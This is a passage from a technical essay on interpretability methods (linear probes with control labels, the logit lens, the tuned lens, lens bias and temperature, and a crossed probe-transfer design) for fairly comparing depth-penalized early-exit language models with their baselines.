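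*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control labels create an unnatural task, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one control label, so memorization is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.48% on control labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper concludes that control accuracy depends partly on what the states encode, not only on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the states. This measure also reflects how much effort the probe needs to extract the labels, and it requires less tuning of the probe's size. To compare two networks, I would report both real and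 control accuracy for each, since the difference between them doesn't show which one changed.

Control labels also have to be assigned to items that appear in both the training and test data. The best possible control score is the share of test words that also appeared in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Random 64-bit strings almost never repeat, so a probe trained on shuffled labels scores at chance on new strings however much it has memorized, and selectivity adds no information beyond the accuracy. Labels that depend on the last eight bits would work, because those bits have only 256 possible values and so recur often.

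Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took two further precautions in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They inserted each state from a language model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly, and the probe predicted whether that run would give the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B only 17% of the states succeeded, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate. They therefore used the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. They also kept all the states from one question together in either the training set or the test set, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other.

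### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. In the formula for the final scores, every later layer adds its update to the state h_k. Setting all those updates to zero leaves

Norm[h_k] · W_U

The logit lens shows what the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing. It requires no training or labels, only one multiplication by the output matrix per state.

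On GPT-2, the logit lens often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind at the earliest layers. By the middle layers, the network's eventual top choice usually ranked high. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why the lens works. Each layer adds to the state, so it is easy to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, also favors many small changes over a few large ones. If that second reason is right, ordinary training spreads a computation over the available layers, and exit losses counteract this.

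A high logit-lens score is more informative than a low one. If the logit lens gives the right answer at layer 6, the network's own head could produce that answer from that state without running the later layers. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) notes that a low score does not mean the answer cannot be decoded from the layer.

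In some penalized networks, training directly optimizes what the logit lens measures. *LayerSkip* has no separate exit heads, so its loss at exit k is the cross-entropy of the logit lens at layer k. A better logit-lens score than the baseline's therefore confirms that the training worked, but it does not show that the network computes the answer at an earlier layer.

This effect can be very local, as in Ouro, which is trained with an exit loss at the end of each loop of 48 layers. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how far the logit lens diverges from the final output, where 0 means identical. The divergence was 0.1 nats at the end of loop 3, but 0.8 nats 47 layers later, one layer before the end of loop 4. Wang and Reid conclude that the states are readable exactly where training made them readable, rather than that the network nearly reached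 its answer, moved away from it and returned in the last layer, as a literal reading of the scores would suggest. Logit-lens scores from exit layers and from the layers between them should therefore not be plotted as one curve, as if they measured the same thing.

### The tuned lens

Zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing layers. If later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the output matrix comes to rely on it, and an early state looks strange without it. Belrose and colleagues therefore first add a learned constant b_k. The layers' coordinates also drift with depth, so they add a learned matrix A_k, and the tuned lens becomes

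TunedLens_k(h_k) = LogitLens(A_k · h_k + b_k)

They call the pair (A_k, b_k) a translator. The network and its output matrix stay frozen, and training minimizes the average of

KL(final output ‖ TunedLens_k(h_k))

over a large body of text. Each translator starts as the identity, which makes it the logit lens. It then takes 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, at 262,144 tokens per step, or about 66 million tokens in all. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and declines linearly. Where possible, the text comes from the validation set of the network's pretraining data, with a separate part held back for testing.

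For GPT-2, the tuned lens learns 2.6 million parameters per layer. Learning a new output matrix for each layer, the more obvious approach, would take about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that this approach also needed more training steps and larger batches, and often made worse predictions.

A probe trained to predict the true next word can improve by learning facts about language that the network lacks, so its predictions can reflect its own training rather than what the network computed. The tuned lens guards against this particular problem because it is trained to match the network's own output, which means it doesn't improve by being right where the network is wrong.

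The tuned lens can still output an answer before the network has worked it out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. The tuned lens output "red" from layer 38 onward and mostly skipped the intermediate step, Mars. Their explanation is that early layers encode what kind of word will follow, and the lens outputs the most likely word of that kind. In roughly the first third of the model, A_k was close to the identity, and the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from b_k, which is the same for every input.

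They compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and with their own Jacobian lens, which replaces the later layers with the average derivative of the final state with respect to h_k. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens recovered those concepts least often, although it predicted the final output best at every layer. This is a serious weakness for telling truncation from restructuring, which depends on the intermediate results. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts most often, but it has trouble with loops. When Wang and Reid used Ouro's final state as the target, the lens produced punctuation throughout the first three loops. It found meaningful content only when they used the end of each loop as the target.

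Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fit the matrix by ordinary least squares instead. They take one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and choose A_k to minimize

Σ ‖A_k · h_k − h_final‖²

before applying the network's own head. This is nearly the affine fit from the cross-depth table, but between two layers of one network. In the 48-layer GPT-2, its top word agreed with the network's final choice more than 20 percentage points more often than the logit lens's did, at every layer up to 44. The method needs far less text than the tuned lens. Its drawback is that squared error counts every high-variance direction of the final state, including any that barely affect the output, while the KL loss counts only errors that change the prediction.

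### Each network has its own target

A probe for true labels tests whether the correct answer can be read linearly from a layer, and this test is the same for both networks. The logit lens shows what the network's own head could already use at that layer. The tuned lens shows what can be read linearly about the network's own final answer, which may differ between a penalized network and its baseline.

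Suppose a heavy penalty on steps has ruined a network, so that it answers "yes" to every input. Its tuned lens reproduces that output perfectly from the first layer, using b_k alone. The baseline solves the task, and its lens needs eight layers to match its final output. A plot of the two divergences would show the penalized network reaching its final output seven layers sooner, although it has computed nothing about the input. A milder version seems quite likely in practice, in which a penalized network falls back on a common answer for difficult inputs. Scoring both lenses against the true labels as well would reveal the failure, because the ruined network would score at chance.

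For a penalized network, "the final output" is also ambiguous. A network that normally exits at layer 6 can still run to layer 12, and its answers at the two layers may differ. A tuned lens trained to predict the layer-12 output would then approximate an answer that the network doesn't normally use.

The logit lens decodes each network's hidden states with that network's own output matrix. When an early-exit network shares one output matrix across its exits, the exit losses train that matrix to decode several depths at once. A higher score than the baseline's at layer 6 could therefore come from a change in the matrix, the hidden states, or both.

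### When the readouts disagree

Different readouts of the same network often first detect the answer several layers apart. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B small puzzles with two groups of symbols linked by the same relations. The model had to find the symbol in the second group that plays the same role as a given symbol in the first. They fitted a linear probe to each layer's states to predict the correct option, and the probe's probability for that option typically rose at an earlier layer than the logit lens's. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports a similar delay in arithmetic, where probes exceeded 80% accuracy from about layer 24 but the logit lens extracted little until layer 30.

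In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) found the same pattern in TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. They gave it tables built from simple formulas such as z = a · b + c. A linear probe could read z from the state at layer 5, but the model's output head gave the right value only around layer 8. They infer that the model computes the answer early and then spends several layers converting it for output.

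That may be right, but their other results allow a different explanation. They also read the product a · b and the number c from the same position at about layer 5. A linear probe can add two numbers that are each linearly readable, so it would find z at layer 5 even if the model added them only in layer 7. Random control labels would not catch this, because the probe would be adding rather than memorizing. A better control would be a sum that the model has no reason to compute, such as a · b − 2c. If the probe reads that just as well, its success with z is no evidence that the model has done the addition.

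With a gap like this, exit losses can make the answer readable to the logit lens at an earlier layer without making the model compute anything earlier. Suppose that joint training moved the logit lens's first correct answer in TabPFN from layer 8 to layer 5, while the probe's stayed at layer 5. Either a change in output format or an earlier addition would explain this. If the probe's first correct answer also moved, from layer 5 to layer 3, a change in output format alone could not explain it, because the product or the inputs must have become readable sooner.

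More flexible readouts find more information, but they make it harder to tell whether the model or the readout computed it. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) places a small neural network in front of the output matrix and treats its gain over the logit lens as information that the state holds in nonlinear form. The gain could also come from the added network itself, because its 512 hidden units can compute things that the model has not.

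Linear probes sometimes read information that never reaches the output. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a language model had to count items in a text. Linear probes predicted the count with an R² of 0.997, which would mean a typical error of about 0.3 if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 20. On the same states, the logit lens never exceeded 23.4% accuracy. The probe's direction aligned with the number words in the output matrix no better than chance, and even the last layer gave the right count for only 38.6% of prompts. A penalized network and its baseline could both score 0.997 on such a probe even if only one used the count to answer.

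## When does a lens misreport what a layer holds?

The logit lens can miss information that the network later uses. How much it misses varies between networks, so the error doesn't cancel when we compare two networks at matched depth. We can measure some of this error without labels by checking how often the lens predicts each word.

### Lens bias

Average a network's final output over all the positions in a large text. The result, p(v), is the probability that the network gives to word v overall. Let q_k(v) be the same average for the lens at layer k. The *lens bias* is the divergence between the two averages:

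bias_k = KL(p ‖ q_k) = Σ_v p(v) · log₂[p(v) / q_k(v)]

Belrose and colleagues call a lens unbiased if the two averages agree for every word. An unbiased lens can still be wrong at nearly every position, because its errors for each word can cancel out across positions.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that, at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of around 4 to 5 bits, measured between its average prediction and the network's. A lens would have a bias of 4 bits if it gave every word a sixteenth of the average probability the network gives it and assigned the rest to words the network never predicts. By comparison, the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, is 0.0068 bits. The paper also uses a variant of the logit lens that keeps the network's last layer, which nostalgebraist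 introduced because the plain version failed on the GPT-Neo family.

Lens bias also sets a minimum for the usual layer-by-layer curve. The KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between two averages is never larger than the average divergence:

KL(p ‖ q_k) ≤ average over positions of KL(final output ‖ lens output)

If a lens has a bias of 4 bits at some layer, its curve cannot fall below 4 bits there, however much information the state holds about the next word. If training removed the bias, the curve could drop by several bits without the state holding any more information.

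When a lens is biased, some of the change in its output from layer to layer is the bias fading. People often treat these outputs as a guess that the network revises as evidence comes in. Belrose and colleagues object that rational revisions have no predictable direction, whereas anyone who knew the lens's bias could bet at layer k that certain words would become more probable by the last layer, and would win on average.

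### Where the bias comes from

When the updates of later layers have a non-zero average, the logit lens leaves the same vector out of every early state and gives too little probability to the words that this vector makes more likely. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be part of this vector. The researchers looked in the last layer of eight language models for dimensions whose median size over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% of values. Pythia 12B has 36 of these among its 5,120 dimensions. When the researchers set all its other dimensions to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, most often "the" and "a", compared with 7,504 for the unmodified model.

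Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so an early state does not yet get this push toward common words. This fits the finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) that the logit lens gives common words far too little probability in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, and that the gap closes with depth. But the explanation does not cover OPT 13B or Gemma 9B, where Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions added almost nothing to the scores of common words.

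A few dimensions with very high variance can also distort the lens, because the final normalization divides the state by its overall size. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions that dominate the covariance of the states. If a state has 5,120 numbers, all about 1 in size except for two at 500, its root mean square is about 10, so normalization shrinks the other 5,118 numbers tenfold, along with the differences they make between word scores. If later layers cancel the two large values before the output, the network's predictions are unaffected, but the logit lens still decodes the shrunken state.

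Belrose and colleagues found that even without those two dimensions, the covariance of the states drifts steadily with depth, so layers farther apart have less similar covariance matrices. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. They trained a translator on one layer and applied it to another to test how well the tuned lens's correction for this drift carries over. The loss rose more when the two layers' covariances were less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

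In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction at more than half the layers is often the token that the network has just read. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports the same behavior in the earliest layers of Mamba, a recurrent language model, even with the tuned lens. The paper attributes it to tied embeddings, where the model uses one matrix both to turn tokens into states and to turn states into scores. The state that enters the first layer is then the token's own row of that matrix, and a row usually has a larger product with itself than with other rows. Tying does not always make the input token dominate for so many layers, because GPT-2 also ties its matrices and the logit lens reads plausible next words from its middle layers.

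Weight tying can also affect how far the tuned lens diverges from the final output. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues trained tuned lenses on a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026). At the input layer, the divergence was about 9.2 bits for the tied model and 7.0 for the untied one. The two versions were also trained on different releases of the dataset, so tying may not explain the whole gap.

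They also found that the shared matrix gets most of its early training signal from its role at the output. Exit losses that use the same matrix would add to that signal, so in a tied network they can change the state that enters the first layer. A lens would then show a difference between the penalized network and its baseline at layer 0.

### Why exit losses favor the penalized network

Most of these errors arise because the lens applies the output matrix to states the matrix was never trained on. Exit losses through a shared head, as in *LayerSkip*, train the matrix on those states. This makes early exits work, but it also makes the logit lens unfair for comparing the network with its baseline, because training has adapted only the early-exit network to the lens.

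The exit loss splits into two parts. Let y be the true next word and q_k the logit lens's prediction from the state h_k. Then

average of −log₂ q_k(y) = H(y | h_k) + average of KL(P(y | h_k) ‖ q_k)

The logit lens's loss at a layer is the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain after the best possible prediction from the layer's state. The second is the extra loss because the lens's prediction is worse than that. Suppose that at layer 6 the first term is 3 bits in both networks, and the second is 5 bits in the baseline but only 0.5 in the penalized network. The lens losses are then 8 and 3.5 bits. The penalized network appears to be 4.5 bits ahead, although its state is no more informative about the next word than the baseline's.

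Exit losses reward reducing either term, while the baseline's training rewards neither at layer 6. The reduction could come entirely from the second term, through a change in the states' format or in the output matrix. Even a real difference in the first term would not show how much of its computation each network has completed, because an ideal reader could do the remaining steps itself.

A lens can miss a large amount of the information in a layer of an ordinary network. *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) kept only two states at layer k, those of the prompt's first and last tokens, and ran them through the remaining layers. The first token comes before the question and holds nothing about it, so any information about the question must already be in the last token's state. With the two states from layer 16, LLaMA-7B answered 84.9% of the yes/no questions in the BoolQ dataset correctly.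 Applying the output head directly to layer 16 gave 0.0%. Random yes/no guesses would score about 50%, so the lens's top word was probably neither "yes" nor "no".

The two-token run shows that a state can hold most of what the answer requires and still have a logit-lens score of zero. It does not show that LLaMA-7B's answer was fixed by layer 16, because the run still uses the later layers. The gap between the two methods was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where Ma and colleagues scored only the candidate answers. On BoolQ, the logit lens reached full accuracy three or four layers later than the two-token method. Restricting the lens to the possible answers is therefore an easy way to remove some of its disadvantage. It would not remove all of it, since Minegishi and colleagues also found that a probe for the correct option rose earlier than the logit lens.

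The size of the penalized network's advantage depends on its exit heads. If each exit has its own head, the exit losses shape the early states to suit heads that the logit lens does not use, so the lens may underestimate the penalized network too. Reading each exit with its own head would restore the advantage, because the baseline has no such heads.

Layer dropping can give a network some of this advantage without any exit loss. When training skips the last few layers for a sample, the output head reads an earlier state. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi and colleagues found that dropping layers at a uniform rate, or at a rate that rises with depth, improved predictions at early exits, but dropping only every other layer did not. Dropping every other layer never removes two neighboring layers together, so the head never reads a state from more than one layer before the end. This is consistent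 with the head benefiting from training on early states, although the two successful schemes may also train the network to rely less on its late layers.

To make the readouts more equal, they also froze each trained model, added new transformer layers at the exits, and trained these layers to reproduce the model's own final output. The models trained with layer dropping still predicted better from early layers than the baselines did. This is good evidence that part of the advantage came from the states themselves rather than the output head. But an added transformer layer can do some of the computation itself, so the experiment does not show which intermediate results the states held.

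Comparisons between models that were never trained for early exit have a similar problem. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) compares eight language models partly by applying each model's output head to its intermediate states and measuring how well the predictions match the final ones. This is a sensible way to test whether a model could exit early without further training, but a poor way to tell which model finishes its computation earliest, because some models' heads may suit their early states better than others.

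Comparing the logit lens with a tuned lens helps to detect misreporting. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies both to ordinary models, looped models and models that gain layers during training, with a separate tuned lens trained for each. If a gap between two models is large under the logit lens but nearly disappears under the tuned lens, much of it probably came from differences in how well their intermediate states fit the output head. To validate the measurement, the paper also checks that an untrained translator reproduces the logit lens and that an exit at full depth reproduces the original model.

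### Errors of the tuned lens

The tuned lens has much lower bias than the logit lens because its training loss penalizes wrong word frequencies. But this training can make it hard to tell whether a prediction comes from the layer's state or from what the translator has learned about the language. In Pythia 6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the last. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the end. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the network starts with statistical guesses and refines them as it takes in more context.

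The alternative is that the tuned lens itself produces the common words, since its KL loss gives the most weight to frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues give three arguments against this:

- The same loss trains the translators at every layer, yet common words dominate only the early ones.
- The tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final output does, so it does not overestimate common words overall.
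- When they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

The argument from average probabilities is weaker than it looks. Suppose the first layer's state held no useful information about the next word. The best translator would ignore the state and always return the average distribution. Its average probabilities would match those of the final output exactly, but its top prediction would always be the most common token, even if that token's average probability were only 5%. This could also explain why common words dominate only in the early layers, which hold the least information about the next word.

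The retraining experiment is better evidence, but it covers only one word. The translator may also have learned how common "the" is from positions where the final output gave it some probability but ranked another word higher. Its constant term could then supply the guess without using the state. Gupta and colleagues are probably right that early states hold little about the next word, but the guess may come from the translator. A useful control is a translator with its matrix set to zero, which cannot use the state, so only the improvement over that control is evidence about the layer.

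They also tested the tuned lens against the model's behavior. They took a state from a run on a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. After an insertion at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but at a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models tested, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The two layers did not match in Llama3-8B, partly because the lens kept ranking "neutral", which was not an option, among its top words.

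The tuned lens did badly on images in *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that receive image patches as if they were tokens. GPT-5 judged whether any of a lens's top five words described the patch. The paper's own method, LatentLens, compares a patch's state with stored states of words from about three million captions and returns the words with the nearest states. The table shows the share of patches with a fitting description, averaged over layers.

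| Language model and image encoder | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 72% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 74% | 11% | 7% |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 77% | 7% | 6% |
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 62% | 7% | 9% |

For OLMo-7B with CLIP, the tuned lens improved on the logit lens in early layers but fell 31 to 44 percentage points in late ones. Limited training may be part of the reason, since Krojer and colleagues used about 1.15 million image tokens per lens, while the original recipe uses 66 million text tokens. A more basic problem is that a tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's output. These models' training loss covers only the words of the caption, so they aren't trained to output anything in particular at the position of an image patch. A tuned lens can therefore reproduce that output well without describing the patch.

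The same problem can occur in text, because a token's state also holds information that only later tokens use. If a penalized network stores an intermediate result at one position for use at another, the tuned lens can miss it at every layer. LatentLens avoids this problem but can be biased toward a few stored words, which in three models were the nearest match for most patches, whatever the image showed. Krojer and colleagues corrected this by rescaling each dimension using its mean and spread.

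A lens's results also depend on the text it was trained on. Ma and colleagues trained a tuned lens on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 70.6% at layer 29 of LLaMA-7B. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the same lens never scored above 52.6%, although the two-token method reached 84.9%. A low score on a new task may therefore mean only that the translator has not been trained to decode that kind of state.

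### Bias and confidence

Two networks can rank the possible answers identically at layer 6 and still have very different divergences, because one gives sharper probabilities. Dividing every score by a *temperature* T before the softmax can correct this difference in confidence. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution and a T above 1 flattens it, without changing the order of the answers.

Suppose both networks end with probabilities in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1 for "yes", "no" and "maybe". At layer 6, the lens already gives this ratio for the penalized network, but it gives 4 : 2 : 1 for the baseline. The table also includes another baseline, for which the lens ranks "no" highest. The table's last column shows each reading at the temperature that brings it closest to the final output.

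| Lens reading at layer 6 | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" | Divergence from final output | After fitting T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalized network | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Baseline, same order | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.13 bits | 0 bits |
| Baseline, wrong order | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.70 bits | 0.60 bits |

For the baseline with the same order, T = ½ doubles the scores, which squares the ratios and turns 4 : 2 : 1 into 16 : 4 : 1. The divergence of 0.13 bits disappears, so it reflected only a lack of sharpness. For the baseline with the wrong order, the best temperature is about 3.2. This flattens the prediction and removes some of the divergence, but most remains because no temperature can move "yes" ahead of "no".

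Lens bias is a separate problem, and a lens can have either one without the other. Suppose the final output gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, while the lens gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both average 0.5 over the inputs, so the lens bias is zero, but the average divergence is 0.33 bits. Dividing the lens's logits by a suitable temperature removes all of this divergence. If a lens consistently gives "the" too little probability, that word's score has to be corrected separately, which a temperature cannot do.

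Exit losses probably affect confidence as well as bias. Cross-entropy penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence, so training tends to give the penalized network sensible probabilities at its exits. The baseline has no such loss at its early layers, and a few very large dimensions can flatten its logit-lens predictions, as in the example where normalization shrank the rest of the state tenfold. Each network therefore needs its own temperature at each layer, fitted on many inputs held out from the comparison. Fitting a separate temperature to each input would use the final output to correct the prediction being tested.

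Confidence also affects where a network appears to finish. With an exit threshold of 0.7, the penalized network in the table would stop at layer 6. The baseline ranks the answers in the same order but would continue past that layer. With a temperature of ½, the baseline would also stop at layer 6 and give the same answer.

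## Does each network need its own probe, and how are the two compared fairly?

Each network needs its own probe. Suppose a linear probe trained on the baseline's layer 6 predicts the right answer for 95% of inputs at that layer, but for only 60% at layer 6 of the penalized network. The penalized network may not have computed the answer yet, or it may represent the answer along directions that this probe doesn't use. We can only distinguish these two cases with a probe trained on the penalized network's own states.

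In the toy example with two numbers per state, a probe trained on the penalized network's state (3z, u) puts all its weight on the first number. It therefore returns u when applied to the baseline's state (u, 3z), and u equals the answer z only half the time. A probe trained on the baseline's state returns z every time.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that feeding one network's states straight into another would fail even if the two differed only in the order of their neurons. A mismatch can also be worse than noise. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes an experiment with separately trained English and German language models, in which a state about another place was inserted into the German model. A state from the German model itself moved the prediction to that place's capital 98%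 of the time. A state from the English model did so 85% of the time after a fitted rotation, and random numbers did so about 50% of the time. Without the rotation, the English state sometimes had the opposite effect. The paper attributes this to the German output head, which it says treats the state as a coherent signal pointing in the wrong direction.

Even within one network, a shared probe can fail on similar states. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, trained transformers on two artificial languages with the same high-level grammar but different words. In the middle layers, translated sentences had similar neighbors in both languages. But when the training data contained no mixed-language sentences, a linear probe for a shared grammatical variable did not transfer from one language to the other, however much data the network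 saw.

When a probe transferred from one network fails on another, training a new probe on the second network shows whether that network contains the information. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that probes transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M through a fitted map worked reasonably well on most datasets but poorly on those about code and language. New probes trained on the larger model recovered full performance, so the failure came from the transfer.

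### How far a lens transfers

Belrose and colleagues applied tuned-lens translators trained on one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers. The less similar the two layers' covariances were, the more the loss rose (rank correlation −0.78), though the rise was small between neighboring layers. It also depended on direction, because translators trained on layers with the two very large dimensions did worse on layers without them than the other way round. A test between two networks should therefore apply each network's lenses to the other.

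Belrose and colleagues also applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own output matrix. On text like LLaMA's training data, this lens diverged from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte more than a lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

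This is a good result for monitoring a model during fine-tuning, but 0.3 bits per byte isn't negligible here. An English token is around four bytes long, so the worst case is more than one bit per token, and an effect of the penalty could easily be smaller than that.

The result also gives no reason to expect transfer between networks trained from scratch. Vicuna started from LLaMA's weights and so inherited its coordinates. Theus and colleagues found that networks with different random initializations can differ by an arbitrary rotation, which a copied translator cannot correct for. A penalized network that starts from a trained baseline is an intermediate case. It inherits the baseline's coordinates, but exit losses then push its early states toward a form the exit heads can decode. Vicuna's fine-tuning put no such direct pressure on its early layers.

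### The crossed design

The failure of a borrowed readout is itself a useful measurement, provided each network also has its own. The *crossed design* reads each network's states at layer k with both networks' readouts. Let L(i, j) be the average loss when the readout of network j reads the states of network i. The transfer cost for network i is then

cost(i, j) = L(i, j) − L(i, i)

The term L(i, i) measures what a readout of this kind can extract from network i at that layer. The cost measures how much of this the other network's readout misses because it reads from the wrong place. The table shows the accuracy of all four combinations in the toy example. The baseline always holds (u, 3z), and the bit v is unrelated to the answer z.

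| Penalized state | Penalized state, own probe | Penalized state, baseline's probe | Baseline state, own probe | Baseline state, penalized network's probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (u, 3z): same format | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (3z, u): change of format | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| (5z, z): answer in both places | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| (v, u): no answer | 50% | 50% | 100% | Not meaningful |

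If the two networks store the answer in different formats, each does well with its own probe and badly with the other's. If the answer is missing from the penalized network, that network's own probe fails too. That probe has learned nothing useful, so its score on the baseline's states doesn't show whether the baseline has the answer.

With the state (5z, z), probe transfer between the networks fails in only one direction. The penalized network stores the answer in the same place as the baseline and adds a stronger copy elsewhere. Its own probe relies mostly on the stronger copy, so it fails on the baseline, but the baseline's probe works on both networks. Exit losses could produce this pattern by adding a copy of the answer for a nearby exit head while the later layers still use the original.

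All four combinations of network and probe need to be scored against the same target, such as the true next word. Otherwise a tuned lens trained on one network can score badly on the other just because the two networks give different final answers.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) show how large this effect can be. They moved probes between six language models, including probes that predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of one kind of probe fell from 0.78 to 0.71 after the move. On one subset of prompts, 98.3% of the drop occurred because the models behaved differently and so had different correct labels, and almost none of it came from a wrong direction in the probe.

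For networks trained from scratch, swapping lenses will usually fail even between two baselines, so the raw performance drop is little evidence of the penalty's effect. The drop becomes informative if one network's states are first rotated into the other's coordinates. Alpman and Altun fitted such rotations on 600 unlabeled sentences. When the labels depended only on the input, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on most tasks. More flexible maps matched the 600 sentences more closely, but the probes did worse because these maps shrank some directions much more than others.

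The crossed design should use a single rotation for all layers, so that a change of format that varies with depth still causes some transfer loss at particular layers. The rotation also needs plenty of text. A rotation fitted on 600 sentences covers at most 599 directions, while the states in Alpman and Altun's models have 2,560 to 4,096. Any information outside those directions would be wrongly counted as transfer loss.

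The drop in score when a probe is moved also depends on the kind of probe. On TruthfulQA, a set of true and false statements, Alpman and Altun compared two probes that differ only in how much they adjust for the spread of the states. The probe with no adjustment scored lower on its own model (0.87 against 0.93) but slightly higher after the move (0.82 against 0.81). Its drop was therefore 0.05 rather than 0.12, although the states were the same. Tuning each probe for accuracy on its own network can therefore exaggerate a change of format.

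### The protocol

**Train comparable networks.** The penalized network and the baseline should have the same backbone, data and number of training steps. Lorenc, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *N-vium*, come close to this with an explicit price on depth. Their language model has exits at several layers, and its prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions at these exits. Training minimizes

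−log π_mix(next word) + β · Σ_k p_k · ℓ_k / L

where π_mix is the mixture, p_k is the weight of exit k, ℓ_k is its layer and L is the total number of layers. The sum is the expected fraction of the layers that a token needs for its prediction, and β is the price. The exits add about 3.3% more parameters, so Lorenc and colleagues widen the baseline's feed-forward layers to compensate. That is fair for comparing speed and quality. For comparing layers, an identical backbone is better, because the extra parameters are in the exits and the widening changes every layer of the baseline.

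Each network gets a readout of the same form and size, trained on the same text for the same number of steps, with the same regularization. Equal training can still favor one network, because a few very large dimensions in a network's activations can slow the fitting of its readout. Doubling the training steps for both readouts is a simple check. If the gap between the networks shrinks, part of it came from unfinished training.

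**Each kind of network should be trained with several seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size mostly had similar accuracy but often chose different answers. On two sets of science questions, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect (a Cohen's κ of roughly 0.5). With only one network of each kind, it is impossible to tell differences due to the seed from an effect of the penalty.

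Sampling error from the test set does not cover this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions implied an error of ±3.4 percentage points, but fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed varied by about twice as much.

**Measure the difference between baselines.** This difference is the yardstick for any effect of the penalty. Let D_k(P, B) be the average divergence between the predictions of a penalized network and a baseline at layer k, each read with its own lens on the same text. Let D_k(B, B′) be the same average for two baselines with different seeds. The quantity of interest is

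excess_k = D_k(P, B) − D_k(B, B′)

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens's perplexity varied less across independently trained models than the logit lens's, so the tuned lens should make a small excess easier to detect.

A few unusual runs can distort the average difference between baselines. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, both with spikes in their training loss. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far final predictions diverge across five seeds from the same collection, including seed 3. Reporting the difference for every pair of baselines, rather than just the average, would make such a run visible.

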